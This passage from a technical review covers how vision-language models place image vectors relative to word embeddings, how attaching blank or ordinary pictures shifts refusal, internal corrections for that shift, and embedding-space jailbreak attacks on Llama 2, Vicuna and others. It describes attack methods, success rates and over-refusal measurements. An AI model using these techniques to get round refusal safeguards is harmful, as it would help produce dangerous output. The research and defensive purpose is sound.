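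Much of the content was already present at the language model's input. A linear classifier could distinguish object patches from background patches using only the projector's output. It scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and applying it to the states in the language model's 78 layers raised the score by at most 0.03.

Lee and colleagues also found that GLM-5.2 represents "cat" in a picture with a different direction from the one it uses to write the word. For a given layer, they computed the direction in which a small change to the image positions most increases the model's tendency to answer "cat". Adding this direction to a picture of a dog made "cat" more likely than "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 trials, and the model began describing a cat, usually of the dog's color. An equally large change along the direction used to write "cat" altered the result in at most one trial. The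 same method hardly worked in three smaller Qwen3 models, even though they named the animals correctly, so the finding may not extend beyond GLM-5.2.

### Separate cones

Similar findings go back at least to *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, in which Shukor and Cord (2024) fed images, video and sound to unmodified language models, mainly the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. Each type of input formed its own narrow cone of vectors pointing in roughly the same direction, and the text vectors formed a separate cone pointing in a different direction. The image, video and sound vectors were also longer than the text vectors in the early layers, and they changed less from one layer to the next. They became more similar to the text vectors in deeper layers, but the cones stayed distinct.

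Despite the separation, the different inputs seemed to rely on much the same parts of the network. Shukor and Cord identified the weights that mattered most for each dataset and measured the overlap between datasets, dividing the number of weights in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.69 between two sets of questions about images, 0.67 between one of those sets and a set of sound recordings, and 0.65 between that same image set and plain text. Their method ranks weights partly by size, which doesn't depend on the input, so some overlap is guaranteed. They also kept only the weights chosen for one type of input and ran the model on another type, which generally reduced its performance only slightly. These results are a reason to doubt that image vectors simply bypass the parts of the network that handle text, though the tests involved captions and ordinary questions, and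 a mechanism as specific as refusal could still behave differently.

### Comparing images with words in context

A token embedding is the same in every sentence, so it may be a poor comparison for an image patch, which the encoder has already processed in the context of the whole picture. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compared image vectors with words in context. They ran about 3 million short image descriptions through each language model and stored the internal states of the words at eight layers. For each image vector, they retrieved the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity. For part of a tower, these might include the state for "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks". They used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five words fitted the patch or something else in the picture, and its judgments agreed with those of human annotators 84% of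 the time.

Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all the layers examined, 68% of image vectors were interpretable in this sense. The figure was 32% when Krojer and colleagues compared the same vectors with plain token embeddings. The judge's standard was fairly lenient, since one related word in five was enough, but only about 12% of vectors met it after one projector's first 100 training steps.

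Even before the first layer, image vectors most resembled words as they are represented in the middle of the model, often at layer 8 or 16. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. It helps explain why image vectors are so far from the vocabulary. The projector learns to produce something like a partly processed word, and partly processed words are themselves unlike token embeddings. In the models the researchers trained with the language model frozen, the cosine between a text vector and its starting point was often below 0.4 by layer 4, while for image vectors it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. Image vectors were also longer than text vectors, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

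How much the plain token embeddings reveal about image vectors depends heavily on the language model. In versions built on OLMo-7B, 34–62% of image vectors had a meaningful word among their five nearest tokens from the input onward, compared with fewer than 20% in versions built on Qwen2-7B. So the GLM-5.2 result, in which image vectors were no closer to tokens than random vectors were, probably doesn't hold for all models.

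Nearest-neighbor methods can also understate how many image vectors are interpretable. In three of the ready-made models, the share of interpretable vectors dropped sharply in some layers. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced these drops to hubs, a few stored states that were the nearest neighbor of most image vectors regardless of the picture. Once they rescaled each coordinate separately for images and text, the hubs disappeared and roughly 50–80% of the vectors were interpretable at every layer. The researchers did not test whether the meanings they read off affect what the model writes, so a high share does not show that the model uses those meanings.

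### Many image vectors carry little

A picture's average position combines vectors that matter with vectors that the model hardly uses. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the image vectors entering LLaVA-1.5-7B into three groups. "Sink" vectors are nearly identical in every picture, and some of them receive a lot of attention inside the language model without contributing content. "Dead" vectors also hardly vary between pictures but receive little attention. The remaining "alive" vectors, about 60% of the total, depend on what the picture shows.

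They tested the division by deleting vectors and measuring the average score on a range of image tasks:

| Vectors deleted from LLaVA-1.5-7B's input | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.7 |
| All sink vectors | 52.8 |
| All dead vectors | 53.7 |
| As many others, chosen at random, as there are dead vectors | 50.1 |

About 230 of the 576 vectors that LLaVA-1.5 receives for a picture could therefore probably be removed without harming its performance on these tasks. This is a reason for caution about any safety study that reports one distance per picture, since a large part of that distance may come from vectors that don't influence the answer. The dead vectors may still affect refusal, which was not among the tasks.

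Fan and colleagues report that the alive vectors are closer to the center of the text embeddings than the dead ones, so position and content may be related within a single picture. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE. Kielian and colleagues note about their own t-SNE maps that only which points are neighbors is meaningful, not the distances between groups. The map is therefore weaker evidence of where the groups lie than the deletion test is that they differ.

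Even alive vectors seldom match the right word in the vocabulary. Fan and colleagues found that only about 2% of the vectors for patches inside a labeled object had the object's label among their five nearest tokens at the input, rising to about 10% after layer 7. Krojer and colleagues found a much higher rate, 32%, with token embeddings, but their judge accepted any related word, including one for something elsewhere in the picture, while Fan and colleagues required the exact label.

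The study also supports the idea that image vectors arrive in a form suited to the middle layers. Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that image vectors skipped the early layers. Its average score was 53.3 when they entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10, compared with 52.7 normally. In another test, they shrank the image vectors to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then transformed them much as they transform text, and the model understood pictures less well. Fan and colleagues infer that image vectors' great length protects them from unnecessary early processing. But the result would look much the same if LLaVA had adapted to long vectors during training.

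### A single score for the gap

Some researchers want a single score for how well a model has integrated images, mainly to judge a training run before starting the next stage. *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that compares the image and text vectors as two clouds of points at every layer of the language model.

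At each layer *k*, they first divide all vectors, image and text alike, by the average length of the text vectors. Text then has an average length of one, and the image vectors keep their length relative to text. After removing extreme outliers, they compute the mean *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ* of each cloud, which describes its spread in all directions, and combine them:

gap*ₖ* = ‖*μ*_image − *μ*_text‖² + Tr(*Σ*_image + *Σ*_text − 2(*Σ*_image *Σ*_text)^½)

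Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Modality Integration Rate (MIR) is the logarithm of the sum of these gaps over all layers, so a lower rate means images and text are closer together. In one dimension, the gap is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the text has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the images have mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, the gap is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25.

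The MIR seems to track how well a model performs after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on increasing numbers of captioned pictures, up to about 1.8 million. The training loss kept falling, but performance after fine-tuning stopped improving before 1 million pictures, and the MIR leveled off with it. In most models, the layer-by-layer gap was widest in the first few layers and narrowed towards the middle, in line with the convergence seen in GLM-5.2.

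But the score doesn't measure whether any image vector has the right meaning. When Huang and colleagues replaced the captions of 100 photographs with unrelated news text, the MIR barely changed. They count this as an advantage because the score doesn't depend on the choice of test data. But it also means that a projector could give every patch of sky a vector that means "dog", and every patch of dog a vector that means "sky", without necessarily changing the overall distribution of image vectors.

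The MIR also depends on vector length, which cosine ignores. If all vectors have length one and every image vector is at a right angle to every text vector, the gap at that layer is exactly 2. If the image vectors are 12.8 times as long as the text vectors, as the speech vectors in Qwen2.5 are, the gap is at least about 139, even if they point in the same directions as the text vectors. A projector could therefore improve its score greatly by producing shorter vectors. Because the MIR adds up all the layers, it also can't distinguish a gap at the input, where the position claim applies, from one further up. Two models with the same MIR could have image vectors in very different places relative to their token embeddings.

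### Soft tokens that start out as words

A programmer can also train soft tokens without an encoder. The usual method starts from the embeddings of real tokens and adjusts them until the model does better at a task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, did this for ordinary tasks such as mathematics and programming. They placed 256 adjustable vectors before the user's question and trained them to make an unchanged model imitate a version of itself that had been trained further. In 22 of 23 settings, the vectors reproduced at least 90% of the improvement from that training.

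After training, 84–100% of the vectors in six models still had their starting token as their nearest token. But in five of the models the vectors had moved far from that token, with a median cosine similarity to it of only 0.25 to 0.34. Random noise has the same effect, as the GPT-J example showed. The nearest token therefore shows where training began but little about what the vectors do.

On mathematics problems, the vectors made one model more likely to question and check its intermediate results, and they closed 86.8% of the gap between its next-token predictions and those of the further-trained version. Written instructions to check its work closed at most 2.1% of the gap.

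## What an ordinary or blank image does to refusal

A plain white picture contains no request or harmful content, so attaching one to a request shows how an image input by itself affects refusal. The first results came from LLaVA and closely related models, and all showed an effect in the same direction.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested three of these models on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests that come with harmless pictures and make sense without them. They sent each request with its own picture, with a blank one and with none, and used another model, Llama-3.1-8B, to judge whether the answers were unsafe:

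| Model | Unsafe, text only | Unsafe, blank picture | Unsafe, original picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91% | 56.87% | 61.53% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.68% | 38.51% | 31.80% |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13% | 52.36% | 57.09% |

The blank image increased unsafe answers nearly as much as the real images did, and in the 13-billion-parameter model it increased them more. The content of the images can't explain this increase. When the smaller LLaVA received a written caption in place of each image, only 5.52% of its answers were unsafe.

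The effect was smaller on other requests. On 330 prompts people wrote to trick chatbots into answering, a blank picture raised the same model's rate of unsafe responses from 12.73% to 23.94%. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) reports a rise from 15% to 34% on another 100 harmful requests.

These models all share LLaVA's basic design, and their image training mostly rewarded helpful answers. The tests also used only harmful requests, so they can't show whether a model that answers more of them has become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or more willing to answer any request.

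### Sensitivity and threshold

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test in September 2026, with 1,319 harmless requests and 655 harmful ones. Both sets come from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, and the harmless requests are phrased to sound risky. None of the requests mentions a picture. The researchers tested 17 open models from nine families. Five of these can either answer straight away or reason in writing first, which makes 22 settings when the two modes are counted separately. The blank picture was a 1024 × 768 pixel white rectangle, and another model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether each answer was a refusal.

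The analysis uses signal detection theory, a standard way of studying yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that every request produces an internal score and that the model refuses when the score is above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, and the scores in each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then:

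sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

A higher *d′* means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower *c* means that it refuses more of both. (The researchers first add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each number of requests, which keeps *z* finite when a model refuses everything or nothing.) The shift that a picture causes is

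Δ = −(*c*, with picture − *c*, text only)

so a positive shift means more refusals.

With text alone, a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B called Clean refused 61.8% of the harmful requests and 20.9% of the harmless ones. Since *z*(0.618) is 0.30 and *z*(0.209) is −0.81, its sensitivity was 1.11 and its threshold about 0.25. With the blank picture, it refused only 29.3% and 4.8%. The *z* values were then about −0.545 and −1.665, so its sensitivity was 1.12 and its threshold about 1.10, a shift of −0.85. The model's refusals separated the two kinds of request as well as before, but it was much more likely to answer both.

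### Some models become stricter

The blank picture clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings (the 95% interval excluded zero). Seven became looser, as LLaVA had in the earlier studies, and ten became stricter. The table gives a selection, and its last two columns show the shifts caused by an everyday photograph and by neutral filler text with as many tokens as the blank picture.

| Model | Harmful refused, text → blank | Harmless refused, text → blank | Shift, blank | Shift, photo | Shift, filler |
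|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% | +0.76 | +0.84 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | +0.73 | +0.86 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% | +0.69 | +0.63 | +0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | +0.52 | +0.53 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mixed | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% | +0.48 | +0.69 | +0.08 |
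| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | −0.29 | −0.22 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% | −0.54 | −0.49 | −0.05 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | −0.85 | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | 93.9% → 69.6% | 43.6% → 20.2% | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.73 |

In the 14 settings where refusal rates changed clearly for both harmless and harmful requests, the two rates always changed in the same direction, as they should if the threshold moved. But sensitivity also changed in some settings, falling in 8 and rising in 3. In Pixtral-12B, the picture halved refusals of harmful requests and left refusals of harmless ones almost unchanged, so the model became worse at separating them. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newer models, became better at this with the picture when its reasoning was off. It refused fewer harmless requests (71.1%, down from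 81.4%) and about as many harmful ones.

The result doesn't depend much on which model judges the refusals. A second judge model agreed with the first on 95.3% of 85,927 answers. It found clear shifts in 18 settings, 16 of which were also clear under the first judge and in the same direction. But neither judge assessed whether an answer contained anything dangerous, so the drop in refusals is an upper limit on what an attacker gains. The study also covers only open models, which Zhang and colleagues ran without the filters that a company might add around a hosted model.

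### Photographs, filler text and blocked attention

Ordinary photographs and a blank picture shifted refusal in similar ways, which suggests that the model isn't just reacting to the strangeness of a white rectangle. Across the 22 settings, the shifts from one fixed photograph had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the blank picture, and the shifts from a rotation of 20 photographs had a correlation of 0.93. The blank picture's size also made little difference. In 11 of the 12 settings with a clear shift where the researchers could test a smaller blank picture, it produced at least 77% of the standard picture's shift. Changing the size or number of blank pictures never reversed a clear shift.

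The added length is a more serious rival explanation, because a picture can take up hundreds or thousands of positions. Zhang and colleagues compared pictures with filler text of the same length in 15 settings that had a clear shift. In nine, the filler moved the threshold far less than the picture did, and in two more, it moved the threshold the opposite way. In the other four, including Gemma-3-12B and MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off, the filler had about as much effect as the picture or more, so length alone could explain those shifts.

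Filler text is made of ordinary token embeddings, so this control comes close to comparing inputs on and off the token manifold at equal length. The comparison isn't clean, because an image also comes with markers that identify it as an image, and training may have taught the model to behave differently whenever a user attaches something.

The researchers then examined how the picture affects refusal. Since a position's state never depends on later positions, a picture placed after the request can't change how the model processes the request's words. But the threshold moved clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order. The picture must therefore act later, through the markers that close the user's turn or through the answer itself.

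To test this, Zhang and colleagues left the picture in the input but blocked all later positions from attending to it:

| Model and requests | Refused, text only | Refused, blank picture | Refused, picture blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
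| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |

Blocking undid all or part of the shift in these four models, whichever direction it had gone. In a fifth, Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, the change was too small to detect clearly with 100 requests. The two LLaVA models receive the picture before the request, so the block also changes how they process the request. The part of the shift that remains in those two is still unexplained.

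### Why another study found that text dominates

A month earlier, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, had concluded from ten open models that refusal depends primarily on the text and not on the image. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect. Five models appear in both studies, and their results can be put side by side:

| Model | Harmful refused, Li and colleagues, text → blank | Harmful refused, Zhang and colleagues, text → blank | Harmless refused, Zhang and colleagues, text → blank |
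|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% → 95.6% | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% → 98.5% | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% → 97.0% | 97.1% → 97.9% | 40.6% → 42.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 99.2% → 99.1% | 87.4% → 83.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% → 91.2% | 95.4% → 89.6% | 31.5% → 27.8% |

The two studies broadly agree on harmful requests but differ in what else they measured. Li and colleagues chose 472 harmful requests that models consistently refuse as text, and their harmless requests were everyday instructions that the models refused at most 6.1% of the time. Both groups are far from the refusal threshold, so a shift in the threshold has little visible effect on them. If a threshold moves by 0.5, a model that refused 97% of a set of requests will refuse 99%, but one that refused 50% will refuse 69%. The risky-sounding harmless requests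 from OR-Bench are close to the threshold in many models, so they reveal a shift that would have been hardly visible in the other study. The ten models also didn't include LLaVA, MiMo-VL or Pixtral, which account for most of the large drops in refusal.

Both conclusions can therefore be true if "primarily" is taken literally. Changing an everyday instruction to a clearly harmful request raises refusal by more than 70 points in all ten models, while adding a blank picture to a harmful request changes refusal by at most 10. The picture has the most effect on requests that the model might have either refused or answered.

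Li and colleagues mainly wanted to find individual neurons that cause refusal, where a neuron is a single number computed in one of the layers. They first picked neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests the model refused and safe ones it answered. They then set each candidate to its average value on safe requests and checked whether the model became less likely to begin with a refusal. Since other neurons can cause refusal when some are silenced, they silenced the confirmed ones and repeated the search twice.

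This gave 48 to 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Silencing them lowered the refusal of harmful requests by 43 points on average across eight conditions, including a blank picture and no picture. A similar search using harmful pictures with a neutral question found at most nine neurons in any model, and silencing those changed the refusal of harmful requests by about one point. Silencing the neurons found with text also lowered refusal by about 20 points when the harm was only in the picture.

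Refusal seems to rely on some of the same parts of the network whether or not the input includes a picture, much as Shukor and Cord found for captions and ordinary questions. But in some models, silencing the neurons mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", and many answers were still refusals. A search for single neurons can also miss a mechanism spread over many.

### Undoing the shift inside the model

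Several groups have tried to locate the effect in the model's internal states. They record the state at the last input position, just before the answer begins, with and without a picture. The shift is the difference between these two states. If the shift causes the model to stop refusing, removing it should restore the refusals.

The simplest correction removes all of it. In the study that tested LLaVA on VLSafe, Liu and colleagues call their method CMRM. It adds to the state with the picture, *h*(picture), the difference between the state for the text alone and the state for the text with a meaningless picture such as a blank one:

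*h*\* = *h*(picture) + α (*h*(text) − *h*(blank))

The strength α works best at about 1. If the user's image is blank, the formula with α = 1 returns exactly *h*(text). CMRM's success on blank images therefore confirms that the state before the answer carries the effect, but it can't show which part of the shift matters.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, try to isolate that part. They compute a safety direction *s* the same way as the refusal direction *r*, but pointing from harmful text to harmless text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, pictures tended to push states along *s*, towards the harmless side. The push was strongest for harmful requests that the model answered. The average shift for these requests had a cosine above 0.7 with *s*, compared with less than 0.2 for those it refused. Blank pictures also pushed states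 in this direction.

Their correction, ShiftDC, replaces the picture with a caption to get a text-only state, takes the shift *m* between the two states, and removes only the component of *m* along *s*:

*x*\* = *x* − ((*m* · *s*) / ‖*s*‖²) *s*

Suppose *s* is (1, 0), the state with the caption is (−3, 1) and the state with the picture is (2, 4). The shift *m* is then (5, 3). ShiftDC removes the 5 and keeps the 3, which gives (−3, 4). The first coordinate returns to its caption value, and the second keeps the information that the picture added.

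*VLM-GUARD* also starts from directions that separate harmful from harmless text. When a request falls on the harmful side, the method strengthens the component of the model's states along these directions, without measuring what the image changed.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, use a different direction. They subtract the average state for harmful requests the model refused from the average for those it answered, and scale the result to length one. If the cosine between this direction and the shift caused by the picture exceeds 0.2, they remove the shift's component along that direction.

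All four groups tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, though with different requests, pictures and judges. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer:

| Correction | Pictures | Text only | With picture | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMRM | blank | 1.91% | 56.87% | 1.24% |
| VLM-Guard | blank | 15% | 34% | 6% |
| ShiftDC | harmful words as an image | 49.2% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
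| Wei and colleagues | harmful scenes and words | – | 84.9% | 12.4% |

In the three cases with a text-only figure, the corrected model was safer than it had been with no picture. A correction that only undid the picture's effect would have returned it to the text-only level. VLM-Guard does more than that, since it also cut the unsafe rate for text-only requests from 15% to 4%. It seems to make the model stricter in general, which would lower the unsafe rate regardless of what had raised it. ShiftDC's low figure might come partly from its captions, which can state explicitly what a picture only suggests.

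Wei and colleagues provide the strongest causal test of the four. Removing an equally large component in a random direction left the unsafe rate at 84.2%. Pushing refused requests along their direction produced unsafe answers to 67.7% to 80.1% of them, compared with at most 1.6% for random pushes. The direction clearly controls refusal in this model. But they defined it by whether the model had refused, so it should control refusal regardless of what a picture does, and the test doesn't explain why pictures push the model's states that way.

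Wei and colleagues also disagree with Zou and colleagues about what the shift means. In the ShiftDC paper, Zou and colleagues argue that pictures make harmful requests look safe to the model. But the text in their data is often innocent and only the picture reveals the harm, so the model may have failed to understand the picture. Wei and colleagues kept the text openly harmful. A simple classifier using the states in the middle and later layers could then separate harmless requests, refused harmful ones and answered harmful ones almost perfectly. Many of the unsafe answers also warned that the activity was illegal or dangerous. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse. The Clean LLaVA result fits this, since its threshold moved while its sensitivity stayed the same. However, sensitivity computed from refusals is only an indirect measure of recognition.

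In their experiments, pictures that showed more of the harmful subject caused larger shifts and more unsafe answers than noisy ones. Zhang and colleagues used photographs unrelated to the requests, so their finding that any picture has about the same effect may not extend to pictures chosen to match a harmful request.

The corrections may also damage the model. Liu and colleagues found that CMRM lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on ScienceQA, a test of school science, by only about two points. When Wei and colleagues ran CMRM, the model's ScienceQA score fell by 18.8 points, and its score on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, fell from 1,755 to 680. If a correction removes much of the model's information about the picture, a safer answer is weak evidence of what caused the unsafe one. Wei and colleagues' own correction left both scores unchanged.

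### The same operation with the opposite result

The average shift caused by harmless pictures makes a fairer test, because its definition doesn't involve refusal. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences* removes this shift from five models, at three layers each. In the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised refusal of harmful requests with pictures from 15.9% to 61.9%, while removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. Removing the average shift did better than removing a random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer.

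Two choices in the audit limit the conclusions it supports. The researchers kept only requests that each model refused as text, so a picture could lower refusal but never raise it. They also counted refusals by looking for set phrases at the start of the answer. By that count, removing the shift raised the refusal rate by 41 points on average, but a judge model that read the answers found a gain of only 8. By the judge's count, the models had still refused 81% to 95% of the requests with the picture attached. Much of the picture's effect may therefore have been on how the models worded their refusals.

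Zhang and colleagues applied nearly the same operation to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which refuses more often when requests include pictures. Adding a blank picture raised its refusals of 100 harmless requests from 44 to 81. Adding the picture's average shift to text-only requests, at one layer and one position, raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it from requests with the picture lowered them from 81 to 64. Random directions had no clear effect. The shift therefore accounts for about half of the picture's effect, but in this model it increases refusals, so the idea that pictures make requests look safer can't explain their effect in general.

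The refusal signal also gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues measured it just before the answer in five models and used its change to predict the change in refusals of harmless requests. The change in the signal accounted for 81% of the drop in the Clean LLaVA and 56% of the rise in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, but it predicted about twice the actual drop in MiMo-VL. In Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct and the Mixed LLaVA, the signal barely changed while refusals rose by 15 to 19 points, so a monitor that relied on it would have missed the rise.

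### What a two-way shift means for the position claim

Blank pictures made models refuse more in ten of the 22 settings, so being off the token manifold does not in itself weaken refusal for these inputs and models. Distance from the token embeddings may still disturb refusal, with something else determining whether models refuse more or less.

In some settings, the effect of a blank image seems to depend on whether the model reasons before answering. GLM-4.6V-Flash uses the same weights with reasoning on or off, so a white picture should become the same soft tokens in both modes. With reasoning off, the picture caused no clear shift (−0.05). With reasoning on, it made the model much looser (−0.64), while filler text of the same length made it stricter. The position of the image vectors can't explain the difference between the modes. The Instruct and Thinking editions of Qwen3-VL-8B also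 differed, shifting by almost the same amount in opposite directions.

The two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B suggest that training affects the direction of the shift. Both were released with VLGuard, a set of safety examples with pictures, which was in the training data of the Mixed version but not the Clean one. The blank picture made the Clean version less likely to refuse and the Mixed version more likely to. A likely reason is that the Mixed version learned to associate pictures with refusing, and the Clean version with helping. However, this is only one pair of models, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the direction of the shift. They also didn't measure how far the image vectors were from the token embeddings, so distance could still affect the size of the shift. Testing that would require varying the distance within one model.

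Pictures can help an attacker even if they don't weaken refusal in every setting, because the attacker can choose the model and whether to attach a picture. In the seven looser settings, a blank picture lowered the refusal of harmful requests by between 4.1 and 32.5 points, with no optimization and nothing for an image filter to catch. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the effect of a blank picture before testing any attack that adds one. Otherwise, a study of LLaVA could credit a carefully designed image with an effect that a blank white image would also have.

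## Attacks that change the embeddings directly

In an embedding-space attack, someone chooses the input vectors to get around refusal, usually by adjusting them until the model answers a request it would normally refuse. A blank picture can also shift refusal, though nobody chose its vectors for that purpose. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues described the attack briefly in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023). Their *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) gave it its standard form, and later papers compare other attacks and defences with it.

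### What the attack optimizes

In the standard form, the request stays as it is. The attacker places one or more extra vectors after it and searches for values that make a chosen opening of the answer, usually a sentence of agreement, as likely as possible:

min *L*(*F*(*e* ‖ *e*_adv), *y*), over all values of *e*_adv

Here *e* holds the embeddings of the request's tokens, *e*_adv holds the added vectors, ‖ joins the two into one sequence, *F* is the model and *y* is the chosen opening. The loss *L* is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to *y*.

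Suppose the opening has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, each based on everything before it. The opening's probability is the product of these, 0.004, and its loss is 5.5. If the added vectors raise the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the opening has a probability of 0.486 and a loss of 0.7. Most of the improvement comes from the first token. In real models, resistance is also strongest in the first few tokens, which is why *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* uses a short target in its version of the attack.

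The attacker doesn't need to specify the rest of the answer, because a model that starts by agreeing usually continues in the same way. But the loss depends only on the opening, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks on Llama 2 with a lower loss did produce more answers that a classifier rated as toxic.

### Why dropping the tokens makes the search easier

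An attacker limited to text has to choose each added token from the model's vocabulary. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Attackers usually guide a search this large with the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each number of the input. But replacing one token with another is a large change, so the gradient often predicts its effect poorly. Text attacks therefore have to run the model on many candidate replacements.

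With free vectors, the attacker can move every vector at once, in small steps whose effects the gradient predicts well. This attack also puts no limit on the size of the vectors. In the 2023 paper, Llama 2 produced the chosen opening for every request in the test set after an average of 8.8 passes through the model, several orders of magnitude fewer than text attacks needed.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* allows a comparison on one model, Gemma-2-9B. A gradient search that rounded its vectors to real tokens got harmful answers to 57.1% of requests, even with ten tries at each. A search without rounding succeeded on 95.3%. The comparison is rough because people graded the rounded attack and a model graded the unrounded one. The rounded attack also added tokens, while the unrounded one changed the request's own vectors. Still, not having to round seems to help a lot. Even an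 attacker who could change only one in 32 of the numbers in each vector succeeded on at least about half of the requests.

### The first results

Schwinn and colleagues attacked four models of 7 billion parameters with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. Two of the models are weak tests of refusal training, because the Mistral model was the base version, without chat training, and LlamaGuard is a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. The other two, Llama 2 and Vicuna, are chat models.

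An individual attack finds separate vectors for each request, and a universal attack finds one set for all of them. The table gives success rates with one, five and 20 added vectors. "Any step" means at least one of about 20 answers collected during the search succeeded. The other rows count a single answer, taken either when the model first produced the chosen opening or at the end of the search.

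| Model and attack | Answer counted | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, individual | first with the opening | 53.8% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| Llama 2, individual | any step | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Llama 2, universal | last step | 79.4% | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Llama 2, universal | any step | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Vicuna, individual | first with the opening | 93.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
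| Vicuna, individual | any step | 99.4% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Vicuna, universal | last step | 85.4% | 87.1% | 71.2% |
| Vicuna, universal | any step | 98.1% | 97.9% | 97.7% |

For individual attacks on Llama 2, counting success at any step adds 32 to 38 points to the success rate. The paper's text gives the any-step result as 100%, but its table shows that figure only for 20 vectors. Any-step success is a reasonable measure of what a patient attacker could get, since someone with their own copy of the model can read all the answers and keep the best, but it doesn't show how reliably one set of vectors works.

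The universal attack also worked on requests not used in the search. With vectors optimized on a quarter of the requests, Llama 2 answered 66.9% to 89.7% of the rest at the last step. The vectors therefore probably act on refusal in general.

Schwinn and colleagues used the same split to compare the universal attack with fine-tuning Llama 2 to stop refusing. Fine-tuning reached a success rate of 88.8%. The attack reached 93.6% partway through its search, with a quarter of the memory and no examples of harmful answers, but its success rate had fallen again by the last step. The fine-tuning was also light, with only 100 examples, so the comparison is better evidence that the attack needs few resources than that it is stronger.

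### Altered vectors that still round to the original text

Schwinn and colleagues did not limit how far the added vectors could move, so their results don't show whether the attack needs vectors that are far from every token. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, adjusted the embeddings of the request's own tokens instead of adding vectors, with a penalty that grew as the embeddings moved away from their starting points. They then replaced each altered vector with the token with the highest cosine similarity to it. This recovered the original request exactly in all four models they tested, so each vector had stayed in the Voronoi cell of its own token. The models still answered most of the AdvBench requests when given the altered vectors.

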